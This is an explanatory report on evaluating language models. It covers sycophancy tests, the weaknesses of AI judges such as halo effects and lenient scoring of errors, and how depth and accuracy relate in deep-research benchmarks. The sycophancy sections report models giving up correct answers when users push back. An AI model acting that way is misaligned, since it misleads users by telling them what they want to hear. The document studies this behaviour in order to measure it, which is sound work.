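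An evaluator can test for sycophancy by asking the same question in three separate conversations. The user gives no opinion in the first, suggests the correct answer in the second, and suggests a wrong answer in the third. Sharma and colleagues used wording such as "I think the answer is [incorrect answer], but I'm really not sure". Even this weak suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27% in the 2023 models they tested.

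The evaluator needs to count how many answers that were right when the user gave no opinion become wrong after the user suggests a wrong answer and, separately, how many that were wrong become right after the user suggests the correct one. In an invented example, two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly when the user gives no opinion.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that became wrong | 7 of 70 (10%) | 21 of 70 (30%) |
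| Wrong answers that became right | 20 of 30 (67%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Total changes | 27 | 27 |

Model A gave up a third as many correct answers as Model B and accepted far more good corrections. Counting every change as sycophancy would still give both models the same rate, 27 changes on 100 questions.

The percentage of errors a model corrects has to be read together with the percentage of correct answers it abandons. A model that copied whatever the user suggested would fix all 30 of its errors when the user was right, but lose all 70 of its correct answers when the user was wrong. Models also sometimes answer differently when the prompt is the same, so the evaluator should repeat the version without the user's opinion to see how many changes happen by chance.

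The overall sycophancy rate in *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) combines two very different behaviours. The researchers asked three models questions on mathematics and medicine, then argued against each answer, offering a wrong alternative if the model had been right and the correct answer if it had been wrong. They counted any switch between right and wrong as sycophancy and reported an overall rate of 58.19%. Models changed from wrong to right in 43.52% of all cases and from right to wrong in only 14.66%.

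The models also rank differently when only harmful changes, from a right answer to a wrong one, are counted. Gemini had the highest overall sycophancy rate of the three, at 62.47%, but the lowest rate of harmful changes, at 9.25%. Claude Sonnet had the highest rate of harmful changes, 18.31%, although its overall rate was lower than Gemini's, at 57.44%.

The subject mattered even more. According to totals calculated from the counts that Fanous and colleagues report, about 10% of the changes in mathematics were from right to wrong, compared with 48% in medicine. These percentages depend partly on how often the models were right to begin with, because a model with few correct answers has few that can become wrong. The invented example therefore divides harmful changes by the number of answers that were right at first.

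### Who disagrees, and in what words

The result also depends on how the model sees the disagreement. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) asked eight models multiple-choice questions and, for each model's answer, got a different answer with reasoning from another model. In one setup, a user gave the second answer as a reply to the model's first answer. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and had to pick the more accurate one.

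On average, the eight models adopted a competing answer 56.1% of the time when it came from the user and 43.6% of the time when they compared the two answers side by side. GPT-4.1 abandoned a correct answer in 23.5% of cases when the user challenged it and in 13.4% when it compared the answers. All of the models except GPT-4o mini were more easily moved by the user. The models could therefore often recognise the better answer but gave it up when a user objected.

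The models switched most often, 84.5% of the time, when the user gave a short, assertive reply with no reasons, such as "The answer should be C". They gave up 75.7% of their correct answers and 92.9% of their wrong ones, a difference of about 17 points. When they compared the answers side by side, they switched less often but chose better, and the difference was about 25 points. Kim and Khashabi suggest that people who dispute an answer should open a new conversation and ask the model to compare it with their own. The study used simulated users, and open-ended questions might give different results.

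A study of newer models found that sounding sure can also reduce agreement. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested whether a short question at the end of a sentence changes how often 106 models agree with it. The test used 20 personal decisions with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as a reply. With the most basic wording, models agreed with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 27.3 percentage points more often than with "Luna is the better choice, right?". The tentative version got more agreement from 103 of the 106 models.

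Many recent models agreed less often when the user added "right?" than when the user asked a neutral question. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement was 24 points higher on average than with the neutral question, and it was higher in 105 models. Some models seem to agree less when the user asks for approval with "right?" but still go along with a preference the user states outright.

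The wording of the neutral question can change the result. Adding "right?" lowered agreement by 7.1 points on average compared with "Is Luna the better choice?", by 1.4 points compared with a question that named both possible cat names, and by 17.0 points compared with "Should I go with Luna?" An evaluator who subtracts a neutral score should therefore try several neutral wordings. Parikh measured only agreement, and a "no" could also be a refusal to choose, so these figures don't show which models give better advice.

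The order of the opinions also affects which one a model favors. Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, asked four models to decide factual bets, first between two of the user's friends and then between the user and a friend. All four leaned towards whichever answer came last, even when neither answer was the user's. They sided with the user more when the user's answer came last. Putting the user's opinion at the end of every question would therefore make a model look more sycophantic than it is. To avoid this, an evaluator can run each question twice, with the opinion first and then last, and compare the changes in both versions.

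## Why do AI judges miss errors in well-written answers?

Like hurried crowdworkers and users who hope to hear that they are right, AI judges give good ratings to false answers. They do so even though they read every line of an answer in seconds and have no opinions of their own for it to flatter. To mark an answer down for an error, a judge has to detect the error, take off enough marks for it, and let the lower score affect the verdict. Researchers have found problems at each of these steps.

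### What judges agree on

For *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and had 21 AI judges pick the better answer in each pair. In separate requests, each judge compared the two answers on 87 attributes, such as depth, humour and factual accuracy. The researchers asked about each attribute twice, swapping the order of the answers, and kept only the choices that stayed the same.

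Judges often agreed on how two answers differed but still picked different winners. In a comparison of two answers about home workouts, 8 judges preferred one and 11 preferred the other. Yet all 19 found the same answer more specific, and all 18 who had a consistent view on insight found the other more insightful. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, or 83.6% if we include the two smallest models, which tended to choose whichever answer came second.

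Agreement was much lower for some attributes than for others. The table covers all 21 judges, but only cases where two judges picked different winners. Two judges who guessed at random would agree half the time.

| Attribute | Agreement between judges | Cases in which both judges made a consistent choice |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 92.5% | 44.4% |
| Depth | 89.6% | 33.7% |
| Hedging | 89.4% | 18.0% |
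| Originality | 80.1% | 20.3% |
| Fluency | 71.3% | 11.9% |
| Final-answer correctness | 66.0% | 9.9% |
| Factual accuracy | 64.2% | 14.8% |
| Calibration | 62.4% | 11.0% |

An AI judge, like a human rater, can see an answer's length, detail and hedges, but it has to know the subject to compare factual accuracy. It also needs that knowledge to assess calibration, which is how well an answer's confidence matches its chance of being right. Missing knowledge can't explain all the disagreement between judges, though, because they also disagreed a good deal about fluency.

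The low figure for factual accuracy comes partly from looking only at cases where judges picked different winners. A judge that finds one answer more accurate will often pick it as the winner, so judges that pick different winners are especially likely to disagree about accuracy. Across all pairs, agreement was 83.0% for factual accuracy, 83.3% for originality and 91.9% for depth. This high overall agreement also depends on discarding inconsistent choices. When Cao and colleagues used only one reading of each attribute, judges agreed on attributes about as often as they agreed on winners (76.5% and 76.7%).

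Judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong. They agreed 89% of the time on which of two answers contained more hallucinations (made-up claims). But the answer that a typical judge thought had fewer hallucinations matched the dataset's label for the better answer only about 55% of the time. Many of those labels record what people preferred, so the labels may account for some of the mismatch. Planting an error in an answer tests judges more directly, because the evaluator knows the error is there.

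### Grading a question you can't answer

A judge without a reference answer has to solve the question itself or go by how convincing the chatbot's answer looks. Suppose a judge grades a chatbot on 100 questions by solving each one and comparing answers. It solves 60 correctly and grades the chatbot's answers to those correctly. On the 40 it gets wrong, the chatbot answers 20 correctly, and the judge marks these wrong because they differ from its own answers. The chatbot makes the same mistake as the judge on another 12, and the judge marks these right. The chatbot makes a different mistake on the last 8, and the judge correctly marks these wrong. The judge therefore grades 68 of the 100 answers correctly, but only 8 of the 40 on questions it got wrong itself.

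*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges' grades with human labels of whether 1,200 model answers were correct. The questions included business and finance, where being correct matters more than style. Without a correct reference answer, the judges graded well mainly on questions they could answer themselves. A good reference helped a great deal, but a judge that relies on a wrong one will mark correct answers as wrong.

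AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three fast, fairly cheap language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. On items where Jev's most confident verdicts disagreed with the human label, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's. About 50% would have matched if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated Jev's answers.

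The judges also agreed more with one another than with people on all seven sets of graded criteria. On one set of replies from AI assistants, agreement averaged 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 between the judges and the human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Noisy human labels could cause some of this gap, as Rao and Callison-Burch point out. But three judges that give the same verdict don't provide three independent checks.

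### Spotting the error and giving the marks anyway

Leading models solve high-school mathematics almost perfectly, so lack of knowledge should matter little when they grade it. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four of them grade 224 exam answers by real students, using a reference solution and a rubric with marks for each step.

Even the best judge matched the expert's score exactly on only 38% of the answers. The judges were off by two points or more on 26% to 49% of the answers, depending on the model. When a second person regraded 50 of the answers, the two human graders gave the same score 82% of the time and never differed by as much as two points.

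In some cases the judge found the mistake and still gave a high score. One student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x*, which equals sin 2*x*, with 2 sin 2*x*, and then worked with the wrong function for the rest of the problem. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, called this a major error in its explanation, but it gave credit for sound reasoning in the later steps and awarded 11 marks out of 14, while the expert gave 2. In another case, the student checked only the first few terms of a sequence and then summed a series incorrectly. Gemini pointed out both problems but gave 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

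Giving credit for correct work that follows an early mistake is a poor way to judge advice. If a chatbot gets a tax threshold wrong and then does flawless arithmetic, the user still pays the wrong amount. Many teachers grade this way, and it can be fair when the aim is to judge what a student understands.

These two cases come from four that Mao and colleagues chose as illustrations, so they don't show how often a judge names an error and then scores it leniently. But they also reviewed all 64 answers on which Gemini was off by two points or more. The most common problem, in 26 of them, was disagreement over how severely to penalise a mistake. In another 20, the student's argument had logical gaps that the expert penalised more heavily than Gemini did.

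When Mao and colleagues told Gemini to verify the work before scoring it, the share of answers on which it was off by two points or more rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. Untidy presentation was not the main cause of the errors, because 89% of 72 badly graded answers were still badly graded after the researchers rewrote them in a standard format without changing the reasoning.

These judges grade AI-written answers more accurately. On 224 solutions that language models wrote to the same problems, Gemini's scores were off by two points or more on 12.8%, less than half the rate for students' work. The student figures therefore probably overstate how badly a judge would grade a chatbot's answers, at least in mathematics.

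### A better assessment inside the model

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that a judge's score can leave out information that the model encodes. The researchers had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it gave a score. They then fitted probes, simple statistical models, to predict experts' ratings from those activations.

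The probes usually matched the experts better than the judges' own scores did. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, agreement with the experts on coherence rose from 0.50 to 0.68 with Gemma and from 0.59 to 0.68 with Qwen. The criterion closest to accuracy is consistency, which measures whether a summary contradicts the article. Agreement on consistency rose from 0.53 to 0.69 with Qwen but fell from 0.64 to 0.56 with Gemma.

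The largest gains were for fluency, where both judges' scores had agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. The low agreement may be partly because the scoring instructions required text without formatting problems, and all of the summaries were in lower case.

The probes also had an advantage over the judges because Haldar and colleagues fitted them on 1,280 summaries with expert ratings. The probes could therefore learn how strictly these experts used the five-point scale, while the judges had only a written rubric. Some of the improvement may come from matching the experts' scale rather than from better information about the summaries. That would still fit the grading of the mathematics exams, where the judge recognised the error but deducted too few marks.

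### Five scores from one impression

A separate accuracy score helps only if the judge can rate accuracy independently of an answer's other qualities. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared each model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Their instructions were to keep the criteria separate.

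Scores on most of the criteria rose and fell together, with correlations above 0.93. Two scores with a correlation of 0.93 share about 86% of their variance (0.93² ≈ 0.86), so the style score would nearly predict the correctness score. A halo effect would produce this pattern. Some of the correlation may be genuine, since a stronger model often writes answers that are both more correct and more complete. But correctness and conciseness have no obvious reason to be so closely correlated.

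According to Haldar and colleagues, crowdworkers who rated the same news summaries also scored the four criteria almost interchangeably, while experts distinguished between them.

Feuer and colleagues also checked whether the five scores explained the verdicts. They fitted this formula:

*o* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*f*₁ + … + *β*₅*f*₅ + *ε*

Here *o* is the overall verdict, each *f* is the score on one criterion, each *β* is the weight that best fits the judge's verdicts, and *ε* is whatever the scores don't explain. They also tried a more flexible version that let the effect of one score depend on another. If a judge followed its rubric, *ε* would be small.

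| Judge | Variance in verdicts that the rubric left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The two findings are compatible. The judges' five scores mostly reflected a single impression of the answer, so together they provided little more information than one score. The verdict depended partly on that impression and partly on something outside the rubric, possibly an unstated preference or random variation.

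An "accuracy" score may therefore mostly reflect the judge's general opinion of the answer. If it does, giving it more weight changes very little, as in the bridge example when the false explanation convinced the rater.

One possible remedy is to score each criterion in a separate request. When Feuer and colleagues tried this, the scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Rao and Callison-Burch, using newer judges, found that the judges shared errors whether they scored the criteria separately or together.

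Feuer and colleagues tested four judges, all now old, on one benchmark with one rubric. Newer judges seem to follow their own assessments more closely. Cao and colleagues could predict about 82% of a typical judge's verdicts from the 87 attributes. Prediction accuracy and explained variance are different measures, so the studies don't show exactly how much judges have improved.

### How much judges care about accuracy

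The weights that Cao and colleagues estimated also show how strongly each attribute is associated with a judge's verdicts. They scaled the weights to average 1, ignoring sign. Final-answer correctness had a weight of 3.9, second only to harmfulness. Factual accuracy had a weight of 1.2, originality 0.4 and depth 0.3, the lowest of the 87 attributes.

Judges therefore don't seem to pick an answer just for its depth. Depth probably matters more than its estimated weight suggests, because it overlaps with completeness and informativeness, which had above-average weights. But these judges clearly favour answers they rate as correct.

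However, a judge can favour the more accurate answer only if it can tell which one that is. The typical judge made a consistent choice about factual accuracy in 40% of pairs, compared with 59% for depth. In many of the remaining pairs, the two answers may have been equally accurate. In others, one answer was probably less accurate but the judge couldn't tell, so its verdict had to rest on qualities it could see.

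Judges also weigh attributes differently. Gemma 3 27B gave empathy more weight than correctness, while the newer Gemma 4 31B put following instructions above correctness. Even when two judges agreed on every attribute that both had assessed consistently (at least 20 attributes), they picked different winners 14.5% of the time. Switching judges may therefore change the winner even if both judges assess the answers' attributes the same way.

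### The penalty for hedging

Like the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues, AI judges tend to mark answers down for hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that measures how judges react to epistemic markers, words that show how sure the writer is. Lee and colleagues tested judges that scored single answers and judges that compared pairs. All the judges, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers with these markers, and the bias was stronger when the markers expressed uncertainty.

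Some penalty for hedging is reasonable, since needless hedges led people to reject correct moves in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues. But a judge that penalises hedging even when the claim is doubtful rewards overconfidence, as human raters can.

Newer judges may treat hedges more sensibly, though the evidence is indirect. In the data from Cao and colleagues, hedging had only about half the average weight, while calibration had nearly twice the average. Judges tended to prefer the answer whose confidence they judged to be justified. But the table of attributes shows that they often disagreed about which answer that was, and a judge that can't determine whether a claim is true can't determine whether it needs a hedge.

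### Where AI judges match people

AI judges match human ratings well on some tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used AI judges for medical tasks, such as checking clinical notes or answers to patients' questions. In the studies that compared the judge with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, though it varied widely between tasks. The studies that skipped this comparison may have used worse judges, so agreement across all 134 could be lower.

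How closely AI judges agree with people depends heavily on the kind of text. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had GPT-4o and four other models of a similar age apply human-written rubrics. The models' scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 for conversational replies, around 0.5 for news summaries and below 0.3 for summaries of biomedical papers. The models matched human preferences on clarity, fluency and engagement, but did poorly on criteria that depended on facts. An evaluator who validates a judge on casual conversation could easily overestimate how well it will grade medical answers.

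The current judges in the study by Rao and Callison-Burch gave the same verdict as people on 70% to 80% of yes-or-no criteria, which covered students' chemistry answers and chatbots' replies about health. On graded criteria, the judges agreed with the human label at least as well as individual raters agreed with one another in four of the six datasets that had several human raters. But the raters didn't agree very closely on those four, so this was not a demanding standard. On learners' essays, where the raters agreed more, the judges did much worse than the raters.

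On six of the seven sets of graded criteria, every language model judge gave lower average scores than the human raters. A strict judge can still cause score inflation. If it takes two points off every answer but misses the errors in polished ones, the polished answers still win.

### Changing the weights without changing the judge

If a judge compares the attributes of two answers correctly but weights them wrongly, an evaluator can keep the comparisons and use new weights to reach a verdict. Cao and colleagues fitted new weights for each dataset to its reference labels, which record which answer was chosen as better. They used three quarters of the pairs for fitting and the rest for testing. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

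Part of that gain came from one unusual dataset. In the pairs the researchers drew from RM-Bench, the better answer always had a plain style and the worse one was long and heavily formatted, so the new weights could succeed by favouring plain answers. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 4.0 percentage points instead of 5.5.

The method needs few labels, as accuracy levelled off after 128 to 256 labelled pairs on the three datasets where Cao and colleagues tested this. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting beat further training of the judge for all four models they tried, but with all the labels, further training did better for three of the four. Reweighting also beat a written rubric with the same six attributes on three of the models and roughly tied on the other. A rubric without weights lists what to consider but leaves the weighting to the judge.

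Nine of the 17 datasets recorded human preferences and two recorded AI preferences, so fitting the new weights to these datasets teaches a judge to reproduce those preferences, including any preference for longer answers. In Nectar, a dataset labelled by AI, the more verbose answer was preferred 79% of the time. In another dataset, whose labels came from benchmark results, the more verbose answer was better only 27% of the time. An evaluator who cares about accuracy therefore needs labels from someone who has checked the claims. Even then, new weights can't correct for an error the judge didn't notice.

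## What does a high score for depth measure?

The AI judges that Cao and colleagues tested usually agreed on which of two answers was deeper. Their agreement suggests that depth can be rated consistently, but it doesn't show what quality the judges are rating. They may consider an answer deep because it explains causes, because it follows a long chain of reasoning, or just because it contains a lot of detail, some of it false.

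Research reports are useful for studying this because they are long and contain many checkable claims. Several companies offer "deep research" systems that search the web, read the pages they find and write a report with sources.

### Insight and accuracy in 900 reports

*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of these systems on the same 100 tasks. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each report out of ten for coverage, insight, clarity, instruction-following and one to three qualities specific to the task. The paper defines insight as the "depth, originality, logic, and value of analysis", so a single score covers depth and three other qualities.

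Wang and colleagues measured accuracy separately from the scored qualities because it requires outside evidence, and they told the model that wrote the task-specific criteria to leave it out. A second AI system picked out checkable statements, such as dates and figures, and searched the web to label each one right, wrong or unknown.

| System | Insight | Coverage | Clarity | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
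| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 8.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 7.53 |
| Qwen3 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 7.17 |
| OpenAI | 7.3 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 7.28 |
| Doubao | 7.0 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 7.06 |
| Grok 4 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 6.92 |
| Perplexity | 6.6 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 6.86 |
| Manus | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 5.95 |
| DeepSeek | 5.2 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 5.25 |

The next table gives the average number of statements per report. "Confirmed" means that the checker labelled a statement right, and "unconfirmed" means that it found too little evidence either way. (Qwen3's counts fall slightly short of its total in the original.)

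| System | Statements | Confirmed | Wrong | Unconfirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 57.9 | 47.7 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0 | 66.7 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 19.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 76.4% |
| OpenAI | 46.0 | 35.0 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 76.2% |
| Qwen3 | 37.5 | 27.1 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 72.4% |
| Doubao | 80.8 | 56.1 | 7.4 | 17.2 | 69.5% |
| Grok 4 | 47.2 | 29.2 | 5.4 | 12.6 | 61.8% |
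| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.3 | 34.8 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 60.7% |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 36.2 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 58.9% |

Claude came second for insight but second from last for the share of statements confirmed. Manus was second from last for insight and had the highest confirmed share. Gemini had the top insight score and the second-highest confirmed share. Some of the smaller gaps in the second table may mean little, since the checker agreed with human experts on only 73% of a sample of 80 statements.

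The systems date from 2025, and the label "Sonnet 4.5" may be wrong. Wang and colleagues list late August 2025 as the collection date for Claude's reports, apparently before Anthropic released that model.

### Working out the rank correlation

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The calculation starts with the difference between each system's two ranks.

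| System | Rank for insight | Rank for share confirmed | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 8 | −6 | 36 |
| Qwen3 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubao | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 6.5 | 7 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Perplexity | 6.5 | 9 | −2.5 | 6.25 |
| Manus | 8 | 1 | 7 | 49 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 3 | 6 | 36 |

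Grok 4 and Perplexity have the same insight score, so they share ranks 6 and 7 and each gets 6.5. The squared differences add up to 133.5. With *n* systems and differences *d*, the standard formula for Spearman's rank correlation is:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 133.5) / (9 × 80) = 1 − 801/720 ≈ −0.11

This formula assumes that there are no ties. Adjusting for the one tie gives −0.12.

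Among these nine systems, the insight ranking did not predict the accuracy ranking. The result holds when GPT-5 judges the insight of the same reports, with a correlation of −0.11. It also holds when we treat unconfirmed statements differently. If we rank the systems by how few of their statements were wrong, the correlation with insight is 0.04.

But nine systems are too few to show that depth and accuracy are unrelated in general. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.6, which is consistent with a fairly strong relationship in either direction, though not with a near-perfect match. Leaving out Manus alone changes the correlation from −0.12 to 0.22. The calculation also compares system averages, so within one system, the more insightful reports could still be more accurate.

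### The share of right claims and the number of right claims

Gemini and DeepSeek had almost the same share of statements confirmed, but Gemini made about 87 checkable statements per report and DeepSeek about 25. A Gemini report therefore contained about 67 confirmed statements and about 20 wrong or unconfirmed ones, compared with about 19 and 6 in a DeepSeek report.

Which report is better depends on what the reader will do with it. A reader exploring an unfamiliar subject who plans to check the important points may prefer the one with 67 confirmed statements. That report also has more than three times as many doubtful statements, which is a problem for a reader who will copy it into a funding application without checking it.

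An evaluator needs both figures, because either one alone is easy to raise. A system can raise the share by making only a few safe claims, and the number by making many claims of any quality.

Claude's and OpenAI's reports had nearly the same number of confirmed statements, averaging 34.8 and 35.0 per report. Claude's also had about three more wrong statements and eight more unconfirmed ones per report, yet the judge gave Claude the higher score for insight, 8.0 against 7.3. Length doesn't explain the higher score, since Claude's reports averaged about 26,000 characters and OpenAI's about 41,000, but Claude's analysis may have been better.

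### Why unconfirmed claims can look like depth

The nine systems made about five unconfirmed statements for every two wrong ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that weakly supported claims are a bigger risk in these reports than outright errors.

Some of the unconfirmed claims may be true. If the checker's other labels are right, Claude's accuracy was between 61% and 89%, and Manus's was between 82% and 96%. These ranges overlap, so Claude could have been more accurate than Manus, but only if most of Claude's unconfirmed claims were true and most of Manus's were false.

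The hardest claims to confirm are often the ones that make a report seem insightful. Suppose two reports explain why a factory closed. One states that energy prices rose, which anyone can look up. The other adds that the rise pushed the plant below the output it needed to cover its costs, and that its managers had decided to close it by March. The second report seems more insightful because it gives a mechanism and a date.

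If the company never published its costs, a fact-checker will find no evidence for or against the second explanation. It could be a sound inference or an invention, and the text would look the same either way. Scoring insight without checking facts therefore favors the second report.

The nine systems fit this account only loosely. Insight has a rank correlation of 0.51 with the number of unconfirmed statements, 0.31 with the number of confirmed statements, and 0.59 with report length. With so few systems, any of these correlations could be due to chance.

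In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to look for errors in 100 reports from each of two systems. GPT-5 found that 80 of the reports by Step Deep Research and 25 of those by Open Deep Research contained conclusions that the retrieved sources didn't support. The two systems' overall quality scores were much closer, at 0.480 and 0.536 respectively.

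The system with fewer unsupported conclusions did get higher quality scores. The gap may have been small because 51 of that system's reports drifted away from the task, compared with 7 of the other's. Also, only Open Deep Research ran on GPT-5, and GPT-5 may have scored its own reports too high.

### How other benchmarks define depth

The tasks in that study came from DeepResearch Bench, a widely used set of 100 research tasks. An AI judge scores each report on four qualities, including depth. A language model writes the detailed criteria for each task, so what counts as depth can vary between tasks. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that such criteria may miss what matters most in an expert report. Their benchmark assesses every report against the same 101 expert-designed items and checks the report's claims separately.

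Depth in DeepResearch Bench is also hard to distinguish from comprehensiveness, another of its four qualities. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reprints both scores for six systems, and the two rankings differ only in the order of fourth and fifth place. A report that covers more topics may really be deeper, but the judge may also be scoring one impression twice, as Feuer and colleagues found with other criteria.

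*DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses "depth" to mean something much closer to accuracy. In this benchmark, a deep question describes its subject without naming it, so answering it takes several steps of reasoning. One example is to identify the 1989 handheld console designed by the creator of the Game & Watch series. A system that identifies the wrong console fails on depth, however rich its discussion is.

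The final verdict in DR-Arena also depends on accuracy, citations and formatting. Gao and colleagues tell the judge to put accuracy first, and an answer with a factual error can't win by the larger of two margins. But they also tell the judge that more citations are generally better, give it each answer's citation count, and ask it to reward bold headers, bullet points and tables.

In one published match, both systems named the right two consoles and gave the same prices and battery details. The judge picked the answer with bullet points. Formatting is a reasonable way to break a tie, but an evaluator shouldn't read the overall ranking as a ranking of depth.

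*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also treats depth as a property of the question, which is shallow if it takes one step of reasoning and deep if it takes at least four. The closest equivalent to a depth score for answers is a group of synthesis criteria, which check whether a report connects its sources instead of listing facts. Another group covers points that a well-informed reader would expect even though the question didn't ask for them. These two groups accounted for 45% to 50% of all failures.

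In ResearchRubrics, errors can reduce the total score. Experts gave each criterion a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for likely mistakes. The judge adds up the weights of the criteria that apply, counting partly met ones as half, and divides by the highest possible total. A report that earns 15 of 20 possible points scores 75%, but if it also makes a mistake with a weight of −5, it scores 50%. This works only for mistakes the experts thought of in advance, so an invented statistic that no criterion covers doesn't lower the score.

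Longer reports tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.28 for two of the three systems. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues think this is largely because longer reports meet more criteria. They acknowledge that judges may also favour length itself, and that separating the two effects would require an experiment that changes a report's length but not its information.

### Depth as a chain of facts

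DRBench Pro, published in October 2026, has the most precise definition. Huang and colleagues start from a Wikipedia article, such as the one on the Cray-1 supercomputer, and follow its links up to three steps away. Each link becomes a yes-or-no criterion that asks whether the report covers the relationship between the two subjects. Depth measures how far the report follows these chains. For a chain without side branches, the score at each link except the last is:

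*D* = 0.25*x* + 0.75*d*(0.75 + 0.25*x*)

Here *x* is 1 if the report covers the link and 0 if it doesn't, and *d* is the score for the rest of the chain. At the last link, *D* is *x*. Suppose a report covers the first and third links of a three-link chain but skips the second. The third link scores 1. The second scores 0.75 × 1 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56, and the first scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.56 ≈ 0.67, which is the score for the whole chain.

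| Links covered | Depth score |
|---|---|
| All three | 1.00 |
| First and third | 0.67 |
| First and second | 0.44 |
| Third only | 0.32 |
| First only | 0.25 |

A report that skips a step but reaches the most distant fact therefore scores higher than one that explains the first two steps and stops. The higher-scoring report is not clearly deeper, since the step it skips may be the one that explains the connection. However, three experts who rated 72 reports for depth mostly agreed with the formula (average rank correlation 0.81). Removing the penalty for skipped steps lowered the correlation to 0.76.

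The best of the 16 systems, Claude Opus 5, scored 61.9% for depth. The next four, from OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI, all scored about 54%. These scores measure how much relevant knowledge a report includes. A false claim about something outside the chains doesn't lower the score, so a report with a very high score can still contain a lot of made-up material elsewhere.

Perplexity's results show how much the definition of depth can matter. In DRBench Pro, its deep research system scored 54.1% for depth, almost level with OpenAI's at 54.3%. In DeepResearchEval, it scored 6.6 for insight, behind OpenAI's at 7.3. The tasks and versions also differ, so the definition may not be the only reason the gap changed.

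### Do depth and accuracy have to trade off?

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues argue that current systems can't combine wide coverage with precision. Their evidence is that Gemini gave 111 citations with 81% accuracy, while Perplexity gave 31 with 90% accuracy. But coverage isn't the same as depth, and two systems are too few to establish a general rule. Gemini also gave a much larger number of accurate citations in total.

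Wang and colleagues' results give little support for the similar trade-off they suggest between the number of statements and their accuracy. The rank correlation between the number of statements and the share confirmed is −0.05. Gemini made the most statements and had the second-highest confirmed share, while Perplexity made far fewer and had the lowest share.

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) provides a more direct test of whether depth comes at the expense of accuracy. Former consultants scored three AI systems' answers to 70 management consulting tasks from 0 to 3 on five criteria. These included analytical rigour, which covers whether the reasoning is sound and deep enough, and data integrity, which covers whether the facts, figures and citations are accurate. If there were a trade-off, answers that scored high on one should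 tend to score low on the other. Instead, the two scores had a positive correlation of 0.62 across the 210 answers.

That correlation probably overstates how closely the two qualities go together. The same consultant scored all five criteria for an answer, so a halo effect may have raised it. Complete failures also raise it. OpenAI's system, for example, got zeros on seven tasks, and on each of them it got a zero for all five criteria.

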